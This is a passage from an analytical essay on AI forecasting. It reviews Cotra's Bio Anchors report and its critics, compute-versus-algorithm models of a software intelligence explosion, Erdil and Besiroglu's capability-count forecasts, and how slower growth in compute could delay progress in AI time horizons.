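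The threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's Ho guesses, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the 9% estimate would exceed it. If they improve 1.57-fold a year, the rate Patel and Han measured in small models, it rises to about 37%. The calibration helps show which quantities matter, but we can't tell from it whether the process has already become self-sustaining.

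It also treats better algorithms as interchangeable with more training compute, which would be wrong if the benefits of those algorithms depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of algorithmic progress and T is training compute. Better algorithms help until A reaches T, and further improvements have no effect until training compute increases. Even brilliant automated researchers would then run out of useful discoveries, unless they could find methods that suited a fixed compute budget.

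Progress could stall for other reasons too. If training requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI almost eliminates the compute that one of them needs, total efficiency only about doubles. In a METR test, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their results levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars, while the returns to human work fell more slowly. That was one run on one task, so it may be weak evidence about better agents.

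Some models leave out limits on compute for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does so, but it accepts that experiment compute could hold up progress and calls the omission "an important restriction".

### Forecasts for the years after automation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a probability of about 60% that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. If those three years include the usual growth in training compute, algorithms would have to improve about seven times as fast as they do now to make up for fixed hardware. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 0.83, a hundredfold increase in researchers would fall just short and a thousandfold increase would be enough, but if it is 0.5, no increase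 would be enough. The faster pace would also have to last for most of a year while ideas became harder to find.

A compute bottleneck doesn't rule out a year of dramatic progress, unless labour and compute are strong complements. It has more effect on what happens after that year. If labour and compute are complements, automating research produces a jump, but further acceleration requires more chips. If near-frontier experiments are the scarce input, even new chips would help only if companies used them to run more experiments rather than to train larger models. If labour can replace compute, forecasts that extrapolate compute stop being useful soon after automation, because research can speed up without more compute.

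Automating AI research later could lead to a larger jump in algorithmic progress. Forethought suggests that higher levels of compute open up unexplored methods. If so, automated researchers who started when training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP might find many methods that were unavailable at 10^27.

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and assumptions behind all of these forecasts are shakier than most people realise. The most direct test would be for a company to give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress, but that would be expensive. As a cheaper test, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

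## The Bio Anchors forecast and its error on algorithms

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her report, usually known as Bio Anchors, gave a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. It extrapolated compute and assumed that better algorithms would reduce the amount needed by a steady proportion each year. The report became the standard forecast of its kind, and the debate over what went wrong with it is largely about that yearly reduction.

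### From brains to a date

Scott Alexander explains the calculation in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). Cotra started from a colleague's estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and assumed that an equally capable AI would need ten times as many. A neural network running at that speed would have roughly 10^15 parameters. Cotra used data on existing models to estimate how much compute it would take to train one, which depends on the "horizon", or how long the model has to wait to learn whether it did well. The horizon is a second for playing a slot machine and may be ten years for founding a company.

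Cotra based three estimates on horizons of minutes, hours and years, and three more on a human childhood, the size of the genome and all of animal evolution.

| Anchor | Training compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's computation during childhood | 10^24 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours | 10^33 | 30% |
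| Brain-sized network, horizon of years | 10^36 | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| All nervous systems during evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights Alexander lists add up to 90%. For comparison, training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so a training run of 10^33 FLOP would have cost $10 quadrillion, far more than anyone has.

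In Cotra's forecast, transformative AI becomes affordable when the cost of training it falls to the budget for the largest training run. She expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years and better algorithms to halve the compute required every two to three years. She expected the budget to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years.

The anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, but the highest and lowest roughly cancel out in the median forecast. When Alexander assumed faster algorithmic progress, slower falls in the price of compute, smaller budgets and different weights on the anchors all at once, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This small shift is weak evidence that the forecast is robust, because the faster algorithms made the date earlier while most of the other changes made it later.

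### How Cotra treated better methods

Alexander's February 2026 review in Astral Codex Ten quotes Cotra's section on algorithms at length. Cotra distinguished steady, incremental progress from "breakthrough" progress, which would bring the difficulty of training a transformative model down from "astronomically large" or "impossible" to "broadly feasible".

For incremental progress she relied mainly on the 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six leading image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 until each was as accurate as AlexNet. The 2019 network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Progress in other software looked similar. On fixed hardware, the time needed to solve a standard set of optimisation problems halved every 13 months between 1996 and 2017.

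Cotra chose a slower rate of algorithmic progress for transformative AI. Researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody had trained a transformative model, so they could reduce the compute it would need only indirectly. They might also have to make progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement, before the total compute requirement halved. She warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of her forecasting model.

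In Alexander's account, the calculation allows for better methods only through the yearly reduction, with no separate date or probability for a breakthrough. He justifies this with an argument based on a discussion in Cotra's report. Someone with no idea how to build a mind could in principle rerun evolution on a computer, so any better method is a way of doing something already possible with less compute. This makes a breakthrough a kind of algorithmic progress, but it gives no reason to think that breakthroughs add up to the same gain every year.

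### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) objects to the forecast through an imaginary conversation with Open Philanthropy. He argues that the compute needed for AGI depends on how much researchers know, and that biology provides almost no evidence about this. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year computers could first draw 20 watts. He thinks an AI will differ from a brain as much in how it uses computation as in how it uses energy.

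Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had improved systematically with power use and had matched insects at about an insect's power. He thought something like this had happened with computation. This is a fair defence of using compute as a rough guide, but it doesn't show how fast the compute requirement will fall.

Yudkowsky's main complaint about algorithms was that the makers of AGI would use a method that consumed compute in a different way, not a more efficient version of Cotra's. He tested her assumption that efficiency doubles every two to three years against past systems. At that rate, a network built with pre-2017 methods should match GPT-2 with only about twice the compute, and a program built with 2006 methods should play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion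 program of 2016. He found both predictions implausible.

The scaling curves that Gundlach's team fitted support him on the first example. They imply that an LSTM would need about 600 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 10^21 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-2. The curves come from much smaller models, but they would have to be very badly wrong for the true figure to be 2. This is strong evidence against a fixed yearly multiplier, but weaker evidence against multipliers in general, because a forecaster who knew how the gain grew with scale could still include it in effective compute.

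Paul Christiano, who helped Cotra with the report, had similar evidence from chess. The program Fritz won the world computer championship in 1995. He estimated that modern algorithms could have won it with about 50 times less compute, and that modern hardware would have reduced the cost by far more than 1,000 times. A factor of 50 over about 20 years is 22% a year, close to Cotra's rate. But software looked much more important when Christiano asked what it would take to play at the standard of 2015, because the old programs couldn't reach that standard by using more compute.

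In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman defended the emphasis on compute. He argued that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and research labour by only a few, and that better hardware had led to many software gains. Mark Xu added that each method works well over some range of compute, and that a new method mainly extends the range. Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that this assumes researchers find the next method quickly. She also doubted that very different methods would all fall on one smooth curve. Her first point matters most, because a decade's delay between methods would make Cotra's date badly wrong even if researchers eventually found every method.

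### Why a new method would bring the date forward

Yudkowsky thought unpredictable breakthroughs would mostly make Cotra's date too late, because researchers look for the cheapest and fastest route. If deep learning would take until 2050, they have 30 years to find something better, and they will switch only if the new method is faster. A new method could therefore make AGI arrive earlier than deep learning alone would have, but not later. If deep learning turns out to be much faster than Cotra thought, her date is also too late.

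Yudkowsky gave an older example, from about 2006, in which someone estimated that evolution had used 10^43 operations to produce the human brain and took this as the computation needed to build AGI. Yudkowsky thought the figure was far too high because it applied to building a mind with no understanding of how to design one, and researchers' understanding was bound to grow. He did not foresee which method would replace blind search, but he expected the requirement to keep falling from evolution's total towards the computation used by a single brain.

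This reasoning works only if the existing route would eventually reach AGI. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. In that case AGI has to wait for the new method, which could take until after 2050. His imaginary opponents make much the same point, and he concedes that there is "some justice" in it. He then separates the claim that Cotra's method gives very little information about the date from the claim that, on his own view of AI, her dates are too late.

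The historical precedents don't clearly favour earlier dates either. Yudkowsky says Moravec predicted in a 1988 book that AGI would arrive in 2010. If so, Moravec expected it too early. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky misread the book, and that Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough computing power for a humanlike machine before 2010, but a personal computer to have it only by 2030. Another reader found a passage where Moravec put human equivalence 40 years away.

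Karnofsky accepted that new approaches might well appear before transformative AI, but was not confident that one would dominate by 2040. Deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs of the previous decade. Methods may have changed more often before 2012 because the earlier ones were making less progress.

Language models have since improved well beyond GPT-3, and people still dispute whether reasoning models count as a new paradigm. In his 2026 review, Alexander credits Yudkowsky with the right overall argument, that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something else before 2050. The first possibility came true, though Yudkowsky had doubted it.

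### What the audit found

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI systems that speed up their own development by helping with research. His report for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) assumes that developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up current methods, "not by discovering new algorithmic paradigms". It treats all algorithmic progress as a multiplier on compute. In a summary post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson guessed that AGI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as an AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. According to Alexander, Davidson's changes to the model moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

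Alexander then used a 2025 assessment by John Crox to compare both forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. They were close on spending and the price of compute, but they expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and the measured rate was 200%, or a factor of 3. Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with the corrected numbers.

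Crox's assessment appears to be *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which makes the same correction but gives different figures. The table compares the two accounts. The growth rates for training compute follow from the other figures, and the last row gives shares on a logarithmic scale.

| Yearly growth | Alexander | *Takeoff speeds update* |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute, expected | 3.6 times | 2.5 times |
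| Effective compute, measured | 10.7 times | 12 times |
| Algorithms, expected and measured | 1.3 and 3 times | 1.3 and 3 times |
| Training compute, expected and measured | 2.8 and 3.6 times | 1.9 and 4 times |
| Share of the error due to algorithms | 77% | 53% |

The lower expected figure is probably closer to Cotra's long-run assumptions. From 2025, her rates for spending, prices and algorithms multiply to growth of about 2.5 times a year. Alexander also gives 3.6 as the measured growth in physical compute, so he may have used the same number twice by mistake. If 2.5 is right, the forecasts underestimated growth in compute almost as badly as growth in algorithmic efficiency.

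Corrected growth rates don't produce a date of 2030 by themselves either. *Takeoff speeds update* makes two changes to Davidson's model and shows how each affects the date when AI could automate the whole economy.

| Change to the model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| A lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The date of 2030 is an average over several scenarios that include both changes. The second change reduces the requirement for AGI from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. It is based on a judgement that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which is hard to establish, according to the post. Alexander says that the choice of anchor made little difference to Cotra's forecast, but the assumed requirement made a large difference to Davidson's. Faster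 algorithms therefore explain only part of the move to 2030.

### How much of the error was really about compute

Alexander blames the image-recognition data for the error on algorithms. He argues that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the obvious improvements, and that progress is faster on hard tasks at the frontier. But Erdil and Besiroglu's nine-month halving time, a gain of 2.5 times a year, also comes from ImageNet, so the difference between images and language can't be the main explanation. AlexNet's accuracy may have been too low a target, or the two estimates may differ by chance, since the wide range around the nine-month figure includes the other estimate of 16 months.

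Cotra's own adjustment accounts for about 30% of the gap between her rate and the one later measured. A halving every 16 months is a gain of about 1.7 times a year, and she reduced this to 1.3.

Scale-dependence accounts for another part of the error. On the curves from Gundlach's team, the Transformer's growing advantage contributes a factor of about 1.6 a year when compute grows fourfold a year, so other improvements must contribute a factor of 1.9 to reach the total of 3. If compute had grown only 1.9-fold a year, as Davidson's settings implied, the Transformer would have contributed a factor of 1.24, and the total would have been about 2.35 with the same other improvements.

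On these assumptions, about 30% of the error on algorithms was really an error about compute. If nearly all algorithmic progress depends on scale, as Gundlach's accounting suggests, the share could be almost two-thirds. That is an upper limit, because part of the Transformer's benefit came as soon as researchers adopted it, without further growth in compute.

A more basic problem with the correction is that the measured rate of 3 times a year includes the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM. That advantage shouldn't count as progress after 2020, because Cotra started from the methods of 2020, which already included the Transformer. Byrnes estimates that learning algorithms, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improve by about 30% a year, the same as Cotra's rate. If he is right, her rate was reasonable for learning algorithms, and she instead missed faster growth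 in compute, the Chinchilla correction and better data.

GPT-3's training compute was ten orders of magnitude below Cotra's 10^33 FLOP anchor. If effective compute grows 2.5 times a year from 2020, it reaches the anchor in about 2045, and at 10.7 times a year, in about 2030. If training compute grows at the measured 3.6 times a year but algorithms improve at only Cotra's 30% a year, the date is about 2035. Correcting the growth in compute alone would therefore have removed ten of the 15 years between the first two dates. The calculation ignores the effect of AI on research and assumes that spending can keep rising at the recent rate. That assumption is harder to defend now than in 2020, because spending is much higher.

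### Whether only the date matters

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends Bio Anchors as a way to narrow the range of plausible dates. He finds the method useful even though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard. Alexander is impressed that correcting one or two of its inputs gives a forecast that still looks sensible six years later.

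Some critics reject this defence and say that a forecast deserves credit only for its final accuracy. They think the report's length and care made a bad number more persuasive. They also object that averaging several estimates reduces error only if each estimate has some connection to the truth. The evolution anchor consists mostly of the computation done by nematode worms, and these critics see little reason to trust the other anchors in a method that gives weight to such a number, even though it happened to offset an anchor at the other extreme.

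Cotra's report conveyed too little uncertainty about its weakest input, algorithmic efficiency. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that the model used a single value for this input when it should have used a range that could change over time. A range that included a threefold improvement per year would have given early dates a higher probability. Alexander notes that Cotra gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as soon as the median forecaster now expects.

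But nobody can test the forecasts' final accuracy until AGI arrives, so Alexander is comparing Cotra's date with later forecasts, which may also be wrong. Even after AGI arrives, Yudkowsky's essay would be hard to score, because he deliberately gave no probabilities for particular years. A correct date also wouldn't show that the reasoning behind it was sound. Cotra could have predicted 2030 by overestimating algorithmic progress and underestimating growth in compute, and a forecaster who copied her model would then be badly wrong as soon as compute growth slowed.

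## Two forecasts in which breakthroughs arrive with compute

Cotra assumed that developers would keep spending more on compute for decades. In two forecasts from 2025, growth in compute slows much sooner, and new methods arrive more slowly as a result. Both are based on the compute-led view, so neither predicts that progress will stop for lack of an idea, but they still put advanced AI years or decades later than a simple extrapolation of recent progress does.

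### Three capabilities gained, several to go

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who wrote the ImageNet study discussed earlier, left the research institute Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, an April 2025 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Erdil guessed that AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does by around 2045. Besiroglu guessed that this would happen about five years sooner.

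Besiroglu counted three major capabilities that AI had gained over roughly ten years: playing complex games such as Go, using language, and the abstract reasoning needed for mathematics and programming. Over about the same time, the training compute of the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude. That is one new capability every three years, or one for every three orders of magnitude. Several more may be needed, such as staying coherent over very long tasks, pursuing goals independently, and understanding images and sound as fully as a person does. But he thought compute could grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres, power plants and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output. At the old rate, that would be enough for one more capability.

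Patel objected that the remaining steps might take little compute. Turning a language model into ChatGPT took perhaps 1% more compute, and so did the first training for reasoning. Besiroglu replied that such steps look easy only in hindsight. Someone who wanted to build a reasoning model in 2015 would first have needed tens of thousands of GPUs, trillions of words of text and many efficiency improvements. He expects agency, the ability to pursue a goal independently, to look just as simple once someone achieves it. Patel answered that researchers in 2015 had nothing to build on, whereas today's language models may already be the main component. Erdil pointed out that people could have thought the same of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go and chess from scratch, but attempts to apply its method to mathematics didn't work very well.

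The argument also depends on compute causing algorithmic progress, because otherwise new methods could keep arriving after growth in compute slowed. Besiroglu pointed out that ordinary software has improved by about 30% a year, roughly in line with hardware, and that AI algorithms began to improve faster when compute began to grow faster. He added that most innovations come from companies with many GPUs, and that the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction were both about using hardware well. Patel doubted that the correlation was causal, since OpenAI had overtaken DeepMind with less compute. Erdil replied that a shortage of either compute or good research can hold a company back, so the company with the most chips won't necessarily win. Nobody has observed how algorithms progress when a whole industry has 30 times less compute.

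### One capability more or fewer

The table shows how much the forecast depends on the number of missing capabilities. It assumes that each one requires three more orders of magnitude of training compute, and that training compute grows fivefold a year until 2030, a total increase of 3.5 orders of magnitude. After that, compute grows either 1.3-fold a year, the recent rate at which chips have become cheaper, or 2.3-fold a year, the rate that reproduces Erdil's date if three capabilities are missing.

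| Capabilities still missing | One every three years | By compute, growing 2.3-fold a year after 2030 | By compute, growing 1.3-fold a year after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2031 | 2037 | 2052 |
| 3 | 2034 | 2045 | 2078 |
| 4 | 2037 | 2054 | 2105 |

After 2030, adding or removing one capability from the count moves the forecast date by eight or 26 years if capabilities arrive with compute, compared with three years if they arrive at a steady rate over time. Whether capabilities arrive with time or with compute therefore matters more than the exact count. Both assumptions fit the past equally well because compute grew at a steady pace throughout.

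The count of past capabilities is also disputable. Compute grew by nine orders of magnitude "since AlexNet", but the list omits AlexNet's own ability to recognise objects in photographs. Including it would lower the growth needed per capability to 2.25 orders of magnitude and move the date for three more capabilities from 2045 to 2039.

The count also does not lead to 2045 on its own. Compute would have to grow more than 200,000-fold in the 15 years after 2030, and cheaper chips would contribute only a factor of about 50. Spending would have to grow about 5,000-fold to supply the rest, which is impossible unless the economy grows explosively. Erdil and Besiroglu expect explosive growth at some point, but mostly as a result of the automation whose date they are trying to forecast. The count is a better reason to expect slower progress after 2030 than to pick a particular year.

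### Barnett's disagreement with Erdil

Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, debated the same argument on Epoch AI's podcast at around the same time. This Barnett is a different person from the Barnett of MIRI who catalogued 36 innovations. Asked when economic growth would stay above 5% a year for a couple of years, Erdil said in about 35 years and Barnett said in 10 to 15. Erdil also said AI that could do any remote job was about 30 years away, a decade later than the date he gave Patel.

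Barnett started from almost the same history. AI had made major gains in games, language and mathematics within about ten years, so if three or four domains were left, the rest might take 10 to 15 years. Erdil answered that those gains had taken nine orders of magnitude of compute, and that only a little more than three would follow by 2030. Barnett called this "a very good point" but still thought one more capability could be very valuable. A model that kept track of a long project could do much ordinary work without the other missing capabilities. He added that if most jobs need several abilities at once, the economic effect may stay small until the last of them arrives and then grow suddenly. Erdil accepted both points, though he didn't think long-term coherence alone would lead to explosive growth.

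They disagreed more about how many capabilities remain. Erdil thinks the list of missing capabilities gets longer as AI improves, because each success exposes a weakness that nobody had noticed while models were failing at easier things. He cited LeCun's questions about what happens when someone moves one object resting on another. Models now answer these questions well, but the economy hasn't transformed as one would expect if that had been the main obstacle. Barnett saw the same record as evidence of general progress. Within a year, models went from doing little better than guessing on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, to beating the graduate students hired for comparison.

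Erdil also gives a reason to expect agency to come late. Computers needed about five orders of magnitude more compute to get from the level of a club chess player to that of a world champion. From this wide range in human ability, he infers that evolution never optimised the brain for chess. Almost everyone can carry out a simple plan and adjust it when something goes wrong, which suggests that evolution strongly optimised the brain for that ability and that it will be difficult to match. He illustrated the difficulty with a puzzle in which a model had to find a password in one of several numbered files, and paid for each file it opened. Under the rules, if a file was empty, so were all the files with lower numbers. The password therefore had to be in the last file, but even reasoning models opened files at random.

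Their debate was largely about transfer, or how far training on one kind of task improves performance on others. Erdil thought it more than 80% likely that a trillion tokens of records of models planning and carrying out work would be enough to give models the agency they currently lack. Nobody has such records, and he didn't know how much it would cost to generate them. This makes the count less reliable, because if models lack agency because they lack data, agency may require far more or far less than three orders of magnitude of compute.

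Even so, both hold a strong form of the compute-led view. Erdil expects researchers to overcome the remaining obstacles by finding new methods as compute grows, not by training ever larger versions of GPT. Barnett suggested a "scaling hypothesis 2.0", in which compute also drives the advances that people credit to clever researchers, and Erdil agreed. A forecaster can therefore accept the compute-led view without predicting an early date, though the view doesn't rule one out. Erdil gave about a 15% chance that AI would match the human brain by 2030. He thought this was more likely to happen in the next five years than in any later five-year period, because he expected compute never to grow so fast again.

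### Capabilities gained since April 2025

Measured by calendar time since the interview, AI should have been about halfway to its next major capability in autumn 2026. It should have been much less far along if measured by compute, since Ho observed that training compute had barely grown in the year to February 2026.

Progress has been greatest on long software tasks. METR's estimated time horizon rose from 39 minutes for o1 to an uncertain 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in little more than a year. If coherence over long tasks is the next capability, it has come much faster than the compute count allows. However, METR (2026) warns that a horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can hand over all shorter tasks to AI, because some are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Research summarised in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would have rejected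 about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Models also did badly on METR's tasks that require judgement.

This could be counted as a whole capability or half of one, because the count doesn't define what a whole capability is. Besiroglu said he would change his mind if an AI downloaded a newly released game, with no guides to it in its training data, and played it to the end. Better programming is only indirect evidence that an AI could do this. In March 2026 METR described asking Opus 4.6 to rebuild two existing games, Slay the Spire and Balatro, which tests whether a model can program for a long time but not whether it can learn an unfamiliar game.

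Revenue is a harder test for Erdil, who considers it more informative than mathematics scores. In 2023 he expected leading AI companies to take about ten years to reach annual revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion. By the time of his debate with Barnett he had shortened his timelines, partly because revenue had grown faster than this. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) relies on unnamed sources for its figure. If the figure is right, it suggests that AI became economically useful sooner than Erdil had expected, though it is well below the $500 billion that Besiroglu said would change his mind substantially.

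### How a compute slowdown lengthens the wait

Whitfill and colleagues avoid the problem of counting capabilities by forecasting the time horizon, a continuous measure. They assume that it depends on A × C, the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. As described earlier, they link A to experiment compute, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Three steps show why algorithms keep pace with compute:

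1. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β.
2. That rate is steady only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so β × (growth of A) = λ × (growth of E).
3. Therefore growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

The horizon and compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. Whitfill and colleagues infer that the horizon is proportional to a fixed power of A × C, which they call γ. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, it follows that

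growth of the horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

These growth rates are logarithmic, so if compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold, its growth rate halves, and so does the horizon's. From the two model families mentioned earlier, they estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. If λ/β is 0.95, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, a tenfold increase in both kinds of compute eventually makes the horizon 7.7 times as long, because the increase also leads to better algorithms.

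For their slowdown scenario, they reconstructed OpenAI's compute from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then applied the company's own spending projections up to 2030. Projected compute follows the earlier trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. They assume that the 2029–30 growth rate continues after that and that chips keep getting cheaper at the past rate.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
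|---|---|
| One-week horizon, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month horizon, 50% success | 4 years |
| One-month horizon, 80% success | 7 years |

The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If growth drops to a third of its old rate, a milestone that was one year away takes three years, and one that was two years away takes six.

Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays further. Among the largest models in each family, the horizon rose a little less with compute than a straight line predicts. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this small shortfall, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven, though they regard the evidence of diminishing returns as weak.

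### What the model leaves out

The model has no separate term for human researchers, but adding one reduces the effect of a slowdown only slightly. The model also leaves out AI systems that do research, and Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast holds only until such systems can speed up progress without more compute. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggests that this may begin when models reach a one-month horizon. If so, the model may stop applying at about the milestone whose date it is meant to predict. Whether automated researchers could speed up progress without more compute depends on how well their labor can substitute for compute, which Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates left open.

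The equation also leaves out breakthroughs that don't depend on growth in compute. If somebody found a much better method with very little compute, A would jump, but under the equation most of the gain would be temporary. A higher A makes further ideas harder to find, so progress would slow until experiment compute had grown enough to catch up. The equation would be wrong about a breakthrough that made later discoveries easier, as a new paradigm might.

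In a survey that Patel described on his podcast, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked AI researchers how much progress they would make with a thirtieth of their compute, and they said about a third as much. In the model, their answer implies a λ of about 0.3. Compute could still matter a lot in the long run, because the steady growth rate depends on λ/β. If ideas become harder to find only slowly, algorithms could improve almost as fast as compute grows, even with a small λ. A single cut in compute would then slow progress temporarily, whereas slower growth in compute would slow it permanently.

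Recent growth in time horizons is a difficult case for the model's main conclusion. *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculates that horizons grew about tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025, up from 3.3-fold before, although growth in compute had not sped up to match. By its figures, two years at the faster rate made horizons about ten times as long as they would have been on the older trend. It attributes the gain to rapid scaling of reinforcement learning, and predicted that growth would return to the old rate in 2026 or 2027. By late 2026, the broader indices still showed no such slowdown.

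A working month is about 167 hours, 14 times the estimated horizon of Opus 4.6. If horizons keep doubling every four months, models would reach one month in about spring 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection begins, and the predicted four-year delay would disappear. Even if the doubling time had returned to seven months after Opus 4.6, models would reach one month in spring 2028. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is too uncertain to make either date reliable, but a slowdown can delay only milestones that AI has not reached when it starts. The 80% horizon is shorter, so a slowdown is more likely to delay when it reaches one month.

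### Why compute growth might slow

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that longer lead times, the delays between planning a project and using its result, would slow growth in compute. Renting a few thousand GPUs takes almost no time, but larger amounts of compute require new construction.

| What the company needs | Approximate investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
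| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 years |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre and power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investors are unlikely to commit to a thousandfold expansion at once, because they don't know what it will earn. Epoch AI expects them to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait for the resulting products to make money and then decide again. Each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time, so each round takes longer than the last. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, which was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth in about 2030, but Epoch AI's adjustment moves this to around 2035. The delay reaches five years only if the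 extra lead times accumulate. Adding one year for each of the 1.8 tenfold increases would give a delay of about two years.

Spending data from 2026 show little sign of a slowdown. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the four companies' planned investment 77% above the $410 billion of 2025. That is slower than the 2.2-fold growth in OpenAI's compute, but the spending figures cover different companies and include more than AI chips. OpenAI's revenue also seems to be ahead of its earlier forecast of $100 billion by 2029, so the company may be able to buy more compute than Whitfill and colleagues assumed.

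The largest data centres have grown even faster. In 2025 Epoch AI thought that xAI's Colossus, which needed about 300 megawatts, was the largest AI supercomputer. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts Colossus 2 first among operational sites in September 2026, with about 946 megawatts. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, while such projects usually take one to two years. Lead times are evidently more flexible than the table suggests, at least for one company. But this doesn't test Epoch AI's main prediction, because the longest delays begin with sites of several gigawatts and with new chip factories.

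Cost may limit growth before construction time does. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that a five-gigawatt site would cost $200 billion, with $140 billion for computing equipment and $60 billion for buildings, cooling and power. If the largest site kept growing threefold a year, it would pass five gigawatts in early 2028. It would then cost more than a quarter of what all four companies planned to invest in 2026. After another year at that rate, it would cost about $600 billion. Growth would probably have to slow soon after that, unless AI was earning enough by then to pay for it.

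### Why a slowdown costs twice

If breakthroughs arrive with compute, forecasts need not include a long wait for an idea, but a slowdown in compute would delay progress more. Epoch AI notes that companies would then run fewer or smaller experiments, which would make new methods harder to discover. Algorithmic progress would therefore slow along with growth in training compute.

With λ/β at 0.95, halving the growth rate of compute slows overall progress by about 26% under the steady-trend assumption, but by 50% under the compute-led view. Under the compute-led view, faster growth in compute would also speed up algorithmic progress, so a forecaster who holds it has to follow investment much more closely than one who assumes a steady trend.

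Epoch AI expected that companies could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for one or two years after growth in their total compute slowed, by using a larger share of it for training. That would leave less compute for experiments than steady growth would have. If experiments produce the new methods, algorithmic progress would weaken while the largest training runs still appeared to be on trend.

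Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast is even more sensitive to compute growth, because it makes the arrival of every major capability depend on compute. A thousandfold increase in training compute takes just over four years if compute grows fivefold a year, eight years if it grows 2.3-fold a year, and 26 years if it grows only as fast as chips become cheaper.

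## Byrnes's case for a sudden breakthrough that needs little compute

Steven Byrnes thinks a single undiscovered method could supply all the capabilities AI still lacks at once, on hardware a hobbyist can buy. Erdil and Besiroglu, by contrast, expect each major new capability to require about a thousand times more training compute than the last. If Byrnes is right, growth in compute is almost no help in forecasting when AGI will arrive, although the world's supply of compute would still affect how fast events unfold afterwards.

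### From the cortex to a gaming card

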